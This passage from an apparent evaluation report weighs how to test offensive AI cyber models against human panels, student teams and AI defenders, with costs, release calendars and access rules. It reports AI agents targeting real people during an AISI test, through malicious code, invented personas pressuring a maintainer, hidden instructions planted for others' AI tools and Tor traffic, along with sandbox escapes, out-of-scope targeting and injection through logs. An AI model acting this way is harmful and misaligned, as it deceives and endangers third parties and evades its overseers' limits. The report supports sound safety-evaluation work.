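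The assumption that professionals are at least as good as students also depends on working conditions. Eight rehearsed students who know an attack is under way might beat three tired analysts who don't. A student victory is therefore weak evidence of how a real SOC would perform at three in the morning, and the limit holds only for professionals working under the same conditions as the students.

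Students may also be the right defenders for assessing the risk to poorly defended organizations. Many small companies and local governments have one or two IT staff and nobody watching alerts at night. An AI that got past eight well-trained students on a fair network would probably get past those staff too, so an evaluator interested in such targets wouldn't need to hire professional analysts.

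## How do calendars and access rules decide which AI models meet human defenders?

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its strongest model about every ten weeks, while the exercises and student competitions with the most defenders take place once a year. An evaluator may have only a few days to test a model before release, and developers let very few people run versions without safeguards. The strongest models are therefore likely to face small panels of employed or security-cleared staff, if they face people at all. Students and volunteers are more likely to defend against models that anyone can use.

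### The two calendars in 2026

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list eleven model launches between 5 February and 7 October, an average of 24 days apart. The table sets Anthropic's and OpenAI's main launches beside events at which people defended networks. Google had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro by late April.

| Month | Model launches | People defending networks |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (5th), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | Student qualifying rounds |
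| March | | Locked Shields rehearsal (25th–26th), western student regional (27th–28th) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (7th, selected companies only), Claude Opus 4.7 (16th), GPT-5.5 (23rd) | Locked Shields (22nd–23rd), student national final (24th–25th) |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 (28th) | Army training week in Tallinn (17th–21st) |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9th), Claude Sonnet 5 (30th) | |
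| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 (24th) | |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st), GPT-6 Astra (3rd), Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22nd), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 (7th) | Standoff exercise in Russia |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th), GPT-6.2 Astra (about the 17th) | Crossed Swords (2nd–6th) |

Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 while the Locked Shields teams were learning their network, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on the second live day. The student final began the next morning. An organiser could have swapped in GPT-5.5 overnight, but nobody would have had time to test it on the range.

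Many launches are of smaller, cheaper models, so counting launches overstates how fast a test goes out of date. The gaps between Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 were 63, 84 and 69 days. OpenAI took about 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Contractors who need several weeks' notice could face a model while it was still its developer's best. A borrowed team that needs three months' notice probably couldn't, unless the evaluator booked the team before knowing which model it would face.

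A model can also improve without a public launch. The stronger Mythos Preview that AISI reported on in May was a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. An evaluator comparing runs with and without defenders should use the same checkpoint for both, because otherwise some of the difference in results may come from the model.

### An exercise that fixes its tools six months ahead

A hypothetical exercise starts on 2 November 2026, the same day as Crossed Swords, and fixes its list of tools on 2 May. OpenAI's newest model on 2 May was GPT-5.5. By 2 November, OpenAI had launched the GPT-5.6 series, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic had made eight launches.

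GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the older GPT-5.5 very probably wouldn't have either. The defenders in this exercise could beat their AI attacker in November and feel reassured, even though OpenAI had launched a far more dangerous model two months earlier.

The result would still be useful, because not every attacker has the newest model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. At that lag, a closed model from May would be roughly as capable as the best open-weight model in November, so the exercise could help organisations prepare for criminals who use free models. But AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

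Organisers could avoid much of the delay by choosing the model last. They would settle the attacking machine, its network permissions, the token limit and the stopping rules in May, rehearse with an older model, and choose the final attacker in mid-October, when GPT-6 Astra would have been six weeks old. Two weeks should be enough for a few undefended runs on a copy of the network, to check that the new model works with the old scaffold and stays within the rules.

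Building a range carries the same risk, as AISI found when two models solved the Zero Energy range the first time it was used. If the five months of building ended shortly before the November tests, it began around June, before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model failed to solve the range, so the range would have been a good test of the models available when building began. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

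That experience is a reason to add human defenders to a range that models have already solved rather than wait for a harder one. The evaluator would still have to equip the range for defenders but could reuse the network. The work would probably take weeks rather than months if the panel were ready.

### What fits inside an access window

The access window is the period when an evaluator may test a particular model, often before its release. According to Constantin, AISI finished its four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, on 17 November, which left it four days to act on AISI's last results. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* the launched model had tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work than the tested version, with extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

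The US government may get longer access. An executive order of June 2026, which Lawfare analysed in October, calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so an evaluator can't count on having the full period.

The next table estimates how many attacks one panel could face. It assumes that a 30-day window starts on a Monday, that attacks last as long as the median undefended runs of the two Astra models, and that resets and briefings take no time. Real totals would therefore be lower.

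| Time available | 15.4-hour attacks, eight-hour days | 15.4-hour attacks, round the clock | 42.6-hour attacks, eight-hour days | 42.6-hour attacks, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weekdays, panel ready | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 days, panel ready | 11 | 46 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 days, first three weeks spent hiring | 3 | 14 | 1 | 5 |

Hiring a panel after the 30-day window opens would use up most of it, so the evaluator has to recruit people beforehand and pay them to be available. At $91 an hour, staffing three seats for the 30 days would cost about $48,000 on weekdays only, or about $197,000 around the clock. Knowing the test requirements early would also help, but when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began its voluntary evaluations, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the standards CAISI would use were unclear.

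Evaluators outside the United States may have to wait for new models until US authorities have tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their latest models before US testing was complete. The request covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If US testing lasts until launch day, a British panel can't test the model before release. AISI did get GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so the policy doesn't always prevent early access.

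Staged releases give some evaluators another chance to test a model before it is widely available. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company began with a limited preview at the US government's request and expected general availability within weeks. OpenAI also offered GPT-6 Astra first to customers in its Daybreak programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The gap was shorter for Astra, which OpenAI planned to release to paying users over the following days. An evaluator already in the programme could start a few days early, but that wouldn't be long enough to find a panel.

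Access can also end without warning. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The company restored general access on 1 July. An evaluator that had booked defenders for 12 trials in that period could have owed them about $50,000 without having a model to test them against. Cancellation terms or a backup model would limit the loss. An open-weight model makes a good backup because its developer can't withdraw a copy the evaluator has already downloaded.

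### Who can face which version

Developers often release one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the two have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable is for general use and blocks some work in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions and is for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and gives outside evaluators versions with or without the training that discourages harmful behaviour.

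Even serious security organisations may not get access quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standardised programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic was still preparing to loosen its cyber safeguards for vetted users, and tbreak reports that only a set of US organisations had access to the model. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved Daybreak users and continues to monitor their use.

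These rules apply to whoever runs the attack. Defenders don't need an account with the developer, since they see only what the model does to the network. But the Astra models devised new attacks on Zero Energy, and a defender who read the logs of a similar trial might learn a technique that works on real companies. A developer would therefore have good reason to ask both the panel and the evaluator to undergo vetting and sign confidentiality agreements. The last column below is an inference from these considerations, not a published rule.

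| Version | Who can run it | Most likely defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable computers | Students, volunteers or any other panel |
| Public model with safeguards | Any customer, within the developer's rules | Students, volunteers and exercise teams |
| Trusted-access model | Vetted organisations | Their own staff, or contractors who sign confidentiality terms |
| Pre-release model, or one with safeguards disabled | A few government and private evaluators | Employed staff or people with security clearance |

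Public models are easy to obtain but may make poor attackers. When safeguards flagged a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude Opus model answered it instead. If that happened partway through an intrusion, the panel would be facing a different model without knowing it. The evaluator should log every refusal and substitution, and shouldn't count an attack blocked by the model's safeguards as a success for the defenders.

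Access restrictions loosen over time. In April, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described a public model weaker than the one available to selected companies. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. If the seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra in about April 2027, around the time of the next student national final.

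The rules also make results hard to compare, because they match weak attackers with amateurs and strong attackers with professionals. If an open-weight model beats most student teams and an unreleased model loses to most professional panels, that doesn't show that the open-weight model is more dangerous, or even that the professionals are better defenders. The evaluator could make the comparison more useful by also testing the open-weight model against some of the professionals, which it can do without anyone's permission.

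### What AISI changed after agents targeted real people

An incident in July 2026 gave evaluators another reason to be careful about who connects to a range. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

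In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

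Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to other tests, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

The agents had been active since 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI said that it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and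 could now resume most of its work.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those two months, so a panel booked for the riskiest tests in September would have missed both. When AISI later ran Zero Energy, it disabled internet access throughout.

Live defenders could make a similar incident more likely. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, and a good panel makes the task harder by closing one route after another. A model with no permitted way back into the network might look for one outside it. Newer models may do this less often. In a test of how models respond to difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Sol's rate was only 3% in AISI's runs, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the setup.

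Cutting the range off from the internet is harder when defenders work from home, because each one needs an outside connection to it. A model that took over a monitoring console might be able to reach a defender's own computer through it. Sandboxes, the sealed environments in which evaluators run models, can also have flaws. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

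The precautions below are inferences from the incident, not AISI's published rules. The safest remote arrangement would be a gateway that sends defenders a picture of a workstation inside the range and accepts only their keystrokes and mouse movements, so they couldn't copy files in or out. The evaluator could lend them laptops and give them a separate channel to talk to each other. Defenders couldn't use their own tools, so they would need more practice beforehand.

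Access rules also need to cover AI assistants. Defenders may want one to summarise logs, but the attacker can plant hidden instructions in those logs. If the assistant runs on a defender's laptop with internet access, the attacker might use it to reach systems outside the range. It would be safer to run the assistant inside the range or to ban it.

Each trial also needs a safety monitor to watch the attacking model. The defenders can't do this job because they see the target network but not necessarily the machine the model works from. One extra person at $91 an hour would add $1,401 to a 15.4-hour trial and $3,877 to a 42.6-hour one. If that person has to stop the model, the evaluator loses the trial and still pays the panel.

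Bringing everyone to one building would remove the remote connections, but the evaluator would have to pay for travel or recruit locally, which favours its own staff over volunteers and students. If a model with its safeguards disabled had to be tested at a single site, it also couldn't be tested at Locked Shields, where most teams defend from their own countries.

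## Can AI defenders or part-time human review replace a full panel?

AI defenders or part-time human review can replace a full panel for some questions. An evaluator can show analysts a recording afterwards to learn whether they would have noticed a model's intrusion, so nobody has to work overnight. Testing whether defenders could have forced the model out requires a person or an AI that acts during the attack. AI defenders can do this for a few dollars an hour, but hardly anyone has checked whether they get the same results as people.

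The table compares the cost of analysts' time under each arrangement for a 15.4-hour attack, at the $91 hourly rate. It assumes that a later review takes two analysts four hours each, and that an on-call analyst works for two hours at full pay and waits for the other 13.4 hours at a quarter of the rate. These assumptions are illustrative, and the costs exclude tokens, engineers and resets.

| Arrangement | Analysts' time | Analysts' pay | What it can't show |
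|---|---|---|---|
| Software counts alerts, nobody responds | None | $0 | Whether anyone would have understood the alerts |
| AI defends throughout | None | $0 | Whether people would have done as well |
| Analysts review a recording | 8 hours | $728 | Whether the model would have survived a response |
| Analyst on call for decisions | 2 hours' work, 13.4 hours' waiting | about $490 | Whether people would have noticed the attack themselves |
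| Full panel of three | 46.2 hours | $4,204 | How a different panel would have done |

### Counting alerts

The evaluator can install ordinary monitoring software on the range, let the model attack and see which alerts it sets off. The evaluator could also add a penalty for alerts, which AISI's ranges lacked in July, for example by ending the run at the first serious alert. Telling the model about the penalty beforehand would give it a reason to avoid setting off alerts.

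Raw alert counts are misleading. In one run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender detected 6,192 password guesses and blocked the attacker's address. The attacker still won by logging in to the monitoring system with its default password and reading the defender's new passwords in the logs. That decisive login looked normal, so a count of alerts from the run would mostly reflect the failed guesses.

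In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attacks against AI defenders and found that detection time was a poor guide to whether the defence succeeded. The fastest detection took about 8 minutes, but that attacker still took over 12 machines, including the defender's own. Another attacker took control of a whole network in 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed.

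### Reviewing the attack later

A recording of an undefended run is a fair test of detection, because a defended attack is the same as an undefended one until a defender acts, provided the model has the same instructions in both. If analysts recognise the intrusion in the second hour of a 15.4-hour run, a live panel of similar skill would have had about 13 hours to respond. If they recognise it only after the model has reached its goal, that panel would probably have lost.

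The analysts should see the logs in their original order, without knowing what comes next. Some recordings should contain no attack, because people who know there is an intruder will search harder than a night shift would. Several analysts can study the same recording, so differences between analysts can be told apart from differences between attacks. Twelve recordings would take 96 hours of analysts' time and cost $8,736, compared with about $50,000 for live defenders. The analysts could also do the work during office hours.

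A later review of an undefended run can't evict the attacker or make it adapt, so it won't show how the attacker would respond to a defender. In another *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* run, the defender blocked the attacker's address, and the attacker spent six hours disguising its address, looking for a way through a remote-access gateway and writing its own password-guessing tools. It failed, but a stronger model might have succeeded.

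### Calling people only for decisions

In an on-call arrangement, software or an AI agent watches the network and phones a person before taking a drastic step, such as disconnecting the mail server. The person might also catch mistakes that the agent can't undo. One AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* switched off password logins on its own machine without setting up another way in, and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise. Someone who had to approve changes to the defender's access could have prevented the lockout.

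But the person can help only if the AI defender calls. In three of the ten attacks on the enterprise range in *Synthetic APTs*, the AI defender never noticed the intruder, so it would not have called anyone. Even when it does call, a person who takes half an hour to answer uses up more than a third of the available time against an attacker that needs 84 minutes. Evaluators should record how long each answer took, because otherwise they could mistake a delay in answering for skill on the attacker's part.

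### The same attacks with and without AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. The defender had information about the network and administrators' passwords, and on the larger ranges it started 30 minutes before the attacker.

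The first set of attacks lasted an hour each. The researchers counted how many flags (files planted on the target machines) the attacker captured.

| Network | No defender | One agent guarding one machine | One agent controlling every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With Opus 4.6 defending, both setups kept the attacker to zero. A single agent controlling every machine cost $2.81 on the smaller network and $1.31 on the larger one, while a separate agent on each machine cost $11 and $63, respectively.

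These zeros are less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the agents set the firewalls to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so the agents lost no points for this, even though it would have halted a real business.

An earlier experiment shows how much the definition of success matters. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes in which two AI teams attacked each other's machine while defending their own. The defending agents fixed at least one weakness in 54% of cases. They did so while keeping every service fully available in 24%, and while also keeping the opponent out in only 15%. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old, but a newer defender could look just as misleadingly good if it weren't penalised for disrupting services.

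*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also used two larger commercial ranges, one modelled on a technology company and one on a military intelligence exercise.

| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 11 of 13 machines in 4h 11m | 6 of 13 in 12h 09m | 11 of 13 in 4h 45m |
| Military | Full control after about 48 hours over several sessions | 0 of 15 in 6h 53m | 0 of 15 in 4h 39m |

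Each combination of range and defender had only one run, and the undefended results varied a lot. In another undefended session on the enterprise range, the attacker also took only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The threefold delay is better evidence that Opus 4.6 made a difference as a defender.

On the military range, the defended attacks stopped after less than seven hours, while the undefended attacker had needed about 48. In its first undefended session there, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines. The two zeros do not mean that the defenders were equally good. The Opus defender found and blocked the attacker within 48 minutes, but alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the researchers credit the range's strong passwords and existing protections for the result.

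### Twenty attacks in five disguises

*Synthetic APTs* used the same two ranges and defenders but ran longer series of attacks. The researchers told the attacker, again Opus 4.6, to imitate one of five known hacking groups: APT28, APT29, APT41, APT44 (all linked to the Russian or Chinese state) or North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation faced each defender once on each range, for about five and a half hours.

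All ten attacks on the enterprise range succeeded. The attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. On the military range, all ten attacks ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, although one attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

The two ranges differed in their passwords and in other ways besides network layout, so they can't support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that layout alone decided who won. The researchers found that the most effective defensive step was changing factory-set passwords on security tools before the attack. In eight of the ten enterprise attacks, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defender's software for managing machines remotely, and used it to issue commands.

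The experiments also cast doubt on a common argument that AI defenders keep a range useful as attackers improve. Across the two studies, the attackers won all 12 defended runs on the enterprise range and none of the 12 on the military one, so wins and losses alone could not show which attacker was stronger. The number of machines lost is more informative, but all the attackers used the same model, so neither study shows whether runs against an AI defender can distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one.

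### How five people compared with automated defenders

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, published in September 2026, has the most direct comparison between AI and human defenders. The automated attacker, Lore, had two hours to attack a network of 37 machines. Defenders could respond only by switching a machine off or cutting it off from other parts of the network. The five human defenders used a log dashboard and a simple web form.

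The researchers compared them with two agents trained by trial and error in a simulator, one of which had trained with false and missing alerts, and with a simple rule that reacted to every recognised sign of attack. The score is the damage done by the attacker plus the disruption caused by the defence, so lower is better. In the "guided" attacks, Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server. In the "exploratory" ones, it chose machines more randomly and had more techniques available. The table shows average scores with simulated employees on the network.

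| Defender | Guided: damage + disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: damage + disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 |
| Nobody | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Other trained agent | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 |

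Human defenders scored better than every automated defender because they were better at ignoring false alarms. Against the guided attack, though, they did no better than having no defender, because the disruption they caused slightly outweighed the damage they prevented. A company that cared less about keeping its machines running would judge them more favourably.

Three people faced the guided attack and scored 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497. If such scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the average score of similar people is about 1,560 to 4,360. The best agent's 5,812 is outside that interval, but the 2,883 for doing nothing is well within it. The two people who faced the exploratory attack scored 2,617 and 3,133, both far better than the best agent's average.

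The gap between the five people and the automated defenders was large enough to suggest that people were better at this task. Results from five people can't show how a team would do or how much professionals vary. No one in the study could have evicted Lore completely, because a technical mistake left its entry machine outside the defenders' control. The automated defenders were small, specialised agents, so a modern language model might do much better or make different mistakes.

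AI defenders may also be misleading when used to compare attackers. All three had somewhat or much more trouble with the exploratory attack than with the guided one, while people's average scores were nearly the same for both. An evaluator relying on the best agent would have judged the exploratory attacker more dangerous, but the human results gave no reason to think so. Because only two people faced one attack and three faced the other, this disagreement could easily be chance, and a larger comparison should check for it.

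### Why use AI defenders, and why distrust them?

The practical case for AI defenders is strong. In the one-hour tests, they cost $1.31 to $2.81 an hour. At that rate, one defender would cost $20 to $43 for a 15.4-hour attack. A defender that cost as much to run as GPT-6.2 Astra did as an attacker would still cost only $168. An evaluator could run 12 copies at once, including overnight, which would suit a four-day access window. Each copy would also start without the experience that a human panel gains from one trial to the next.

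An evaluator can also keep the same AI defender for years, particularly if it is an open-weight model. That would make attackers from different years easier to compare than in a military exercise whose teams change annually. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues for upgrading defenders as attackers improve, so that the test stays difficult. But upgrading makes old and new scores hard to compare, so the evaluator would need to run both a fixed defender and a current one.

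Organisations increasingly use AI for defence, so an AI defender may in some cases be more realistic than a panel without one. But most organisations probably don't let AI act as freely as it did in these experiments. As Martin reports, the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects automated defences to struggle to keep up with AI attacks, and the all-AI teams in the student competitions finished behind the best human teams.

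People also make some of the AI defenders' mistakes, such as forgetting to change default passwords. Other mistakes seem less likely from a trained analyst, such as sending out 66 parallel agents that mostly worked on the wrong problem. If an attacker wins because of a mistake like that, the evaluator learns little about how the attacker would do against human defenders.

Attackers can exploit AI defenders in ways that wouldn't work on a human panel. During development of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent found the defender's written instructions, which included administrators' passwords, on a computer the two agents shared, and used them to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Attackers could also plant instructions for an AI defender in the logs.

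*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acknowledges that its results probably also exaggerate how well its AI defenders detect intrusions, because the attackers were noisy. Despite instructions to be stealthy, they scanned networks and guessed passwords in ways that set off many alerts.

### Checking an AI defender against people

A small set of human trials could show whether an AI defender is a good enough substitute. For example, an evaluator could choose four attackers of different strengths and run each against three human panels, for 12 live trials. The AI defender would then face each attacker 20 times on the same range. It should have the same information, tools, powers and preparation time as the human panels, and the same penalty for disrupting the business.

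Comparisons between AI defenders and human panels should use attackers that people sometimes beat. If the attackers nearly always win, a useless AI defender would match the human panels' results simply by losing. If the AI and the human panel each lost 90% of their trials independently, their results would match 82% of the time by chance.

The evaluator should compare how often each attacker reached its goal, how long the defenders took to notice and remove it, and how much disruption they caused. It should decide before the trials what would count as agreement. Most importantly, people and the AI defender should rank the attackers in the same order, since an AI defender that is consistently weaker than people can still show which model is more dangerous. Like student teams, an AI defender could also screen out weak attackers before the human trials.

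Twelve trials are enough to detect only large disagreements. If a model beats all three of its human panels, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the model's true success rate is above about 37%. Recordings would add cheaper evidence on detection, because people and the AI defender can study the same attack. If they agreed on all 12 of 12 recordings, the 95% lower limit on their agreement rate would be about 78%.

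The evaluator should also run the attacker regularly with no defender. In the study with five people, Lore malfunctioned in some early rounds, and the researchers at first credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those from rounds where the defender did nothing. After that, they began each day by checking that Lore could still succeed unopposed.

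Passing these checks would justify using the AI defender only against similar attackers. A new model that stays quiet for hours might fool the AI defender but not people, or the reverse. The evaluator should therefore repeat a few human trials whenever an attacker behaves in a new way or the defender's own model changes.

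## How many trials does a given budget buy, and how should they be spent?

A budget of $100,000 buys about ten live trials with a three-seat professional panel, if the evaluator already has a range and the attacker is as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra. Without defenders, the part of the budget spent on trials would cover the tokens for about 357 runs. With only ten live trials, an evaluator has to choose which models to test against a panel.

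### How many runs models get without defenders

Runs were cheap in the July comparison that led to AISI's incident report, but AISI still gave 78 of the 122, nearly two-thirds, to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That left 44 for the other five models, or between four and five per model on each range if AISI divided them evenly.

About ten runs per model on each range is more common. In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and the two oldest had no long runs. The open-weight models that AISI reported on in July also had ten runs each.

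Ten live trials would therefore match the usual number of runs for one model on one range. Matching all 122 runs with live trials would cost about $706,000 at the price calculated below.

### What $100,000 buys

This budget is illustrative. It sets aside $40,000 for fixed costs and spends the other $60,000 on trials. Using the cost formula given earlier, with $4,620 for three defenders at $100 an hour and $1,000 for support staff, the sum is:

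$4,620 + $168 for the model + $1,000 for support = $5,788 per trial

$60,000 ÷ $5,788 = 10.4 trials

The $40,000 would pay for about 440 hours of engineering at $91 an hour. That might be enough to add log collection and a defender console to an existing range, but it wouldn't cover building another Zero Energy, since the earlier estimate for labour alone was $273,000.

The $1,000 for support is also low, since it covers only about 11 hours of one person's time. The next table shows how much the number of trials falls under the fuller assumptions used earlier, which include briefing, a referee and an engineer on duty throughout.

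| Assumptions | Marginal cost per trial | Trials for $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean support, defenders at $100 an hour | $5,788 | 10 |
| Full support, everyone at $91 an hour | $8,630 | 6 |
| The same, plus a safety monitor | $10,031 | 5 |
| Full support, defenders at $200 an hour | about $15,000 | 4 |
| Full support at $91, attacks as long as GPT-6 Astra's median | $21,270 | 2 |

A second round of trials is cheaper because the evaluator has already paid the fixed cost. At the lean price, $200,000 would then buy 27 trials rather than 20. Two small projects that each adapt their own range therefore get fewer trials than one larger project with the same total budget.

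Some of the budget should be kept in reserve for reruns. *RangeFactory* (2026), which describes a way of building many test networks automatically, reruns any attack that an infrastructure fault interrupts and excludes the interrupted run from the results, but counts refusals and early stops as failures. The same rule would suit live trials, though the evaluator would have to pay the panel twice. On Zero Energy, a fault cut short one of the 24 runs of the two Astra models. If live trials failed at that rate, ten of them would have a 35% chance of at least one interruption, and the $2,120 left over wouldn't cover a repeat. Planning nine trials and reserving the money for a tenth would be safer.

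The figure of 357 undefended runs is too high because it counts only the cost of tokens. After the July incident, AISI committed to monitoring its tests in real time. If one person at $91 an hour watched every run from start to finish, each run would cost $1,569, and $60,000 would buy 38. If that person could watch ten runs at once, the same budget would buy 194. Software can probably do much of the watching, so the real number may be higher still. Even with monitoring, an undefended run is far cheaper than a live trial.

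### The same money with other defenders

The next table compares four kinds of panel, using figures from earlier in the report. A team-day is one team defending for one eight-hour day, so an attack of about 15 or 16 hours takes two team-days. The value of the defenders' time is calculated at $91 an hour and excludes preparation. All prices are estimates, and the last column is an inference from how developers restrict access.

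| Defenders | Evaluator's price per trial | Value of defenders' time | Team-days a year | Notice needed | Models they could probably face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional panel | $5,788 | $4,204 | 20 on this budget | Several weeks, or up to three months for a borrowed team | Any, though unreleased models may require cleared staff |
| Locked Shields team | about $1,100 | $364,000 | 32, plus 32 at the rehearsal | Several months | Public and open-weight |
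| Student team at a regional final | about $4,500 | $11,648 | about 144, plus 20 at the national final | Several months | Public and open-weight |
| Three volunteers | $1,168 | $4,204 | 24 for a team that plays one weekend a month | Several weeks | Public and open-weight |

The student price includes tokens, a $20,000 sponsorship package shared by eight teams, and two engineers for ten days, as in the Locked Shields estimate. The 144 team-days figure is based on nine regional finals, each with eight teams and lasting two days. No organiser is known to have sold a place to an autonomous attacker, so both event prices are guesses.

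The budget limits the number of professional trials, while the event schedule limits the number of trials at the other events. Using all 16 Locked Shields teams would cost about $17,400, since the organisers supply the range, but the remaining $82,600 couldn't pay for another Locked Shields team until the following year. Two student regionals would cost about $72,000 and provide 16 teams.

A budget of $60,000 would pay for 51 trials with volunteers, but running them would take about ten months, because they need 102 team-days and five teams would each work one weekend a month. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would replace its strongest model four times over those months.

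Combining panels makes better use of the money. For the same $100,000, an evaluator could run seven professional trials instead of ten and enter Locked Shields, which would add 16 exercise teams. It shouldn't pool the results, since the networks, rules and defenders would all differ. But it could use the same public model in both to see whether the exercise teams do roughly as well as the professionals.

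### Ten trials of one model, or a few of several

Ten professional trials could all go to one model, or they could be divided between two models at five each or among four at two or three each. With no wins in ten trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, as with the ten student teams. With no wins in five trials, it could be as high as 45%.

Two or three trials each are too few to rank four models. They could still reveal a surprise, such as a model getting past the panel twice when everyone expected it to lose. An evaluator that knows little about how models behave under pressure might reasonably start with a few trials of each, then decide which model to study properly.

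*RangeFactory* maximizes breadth by running each combination of model, network and condition only once, with a cap of 300 turns or one hour per run. This works because its networks are cheap to make and no one has to defend them. The paper also warns that four versions of the same attack route are matched observations, not four independent tests. Live trials have a similar problem, because five attacks on one panel reveal more about that panel than about defenders in general. One attack on each of five panels would be better evidence, but the evaluator would have to brief 15 people instead of three.

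Because defenders learn the network as they go, an evaluator with one panel and two models should run the two models' trials in random order and not tell the panel which model is attacking.

### Spending everything on the strongest model

Governments mostly want to know how bad an AI intrusion could get, so an evaluator may want to use all ten trials on the most capable model available. If the panel stops that model, it would presumably stop weaker ones too.

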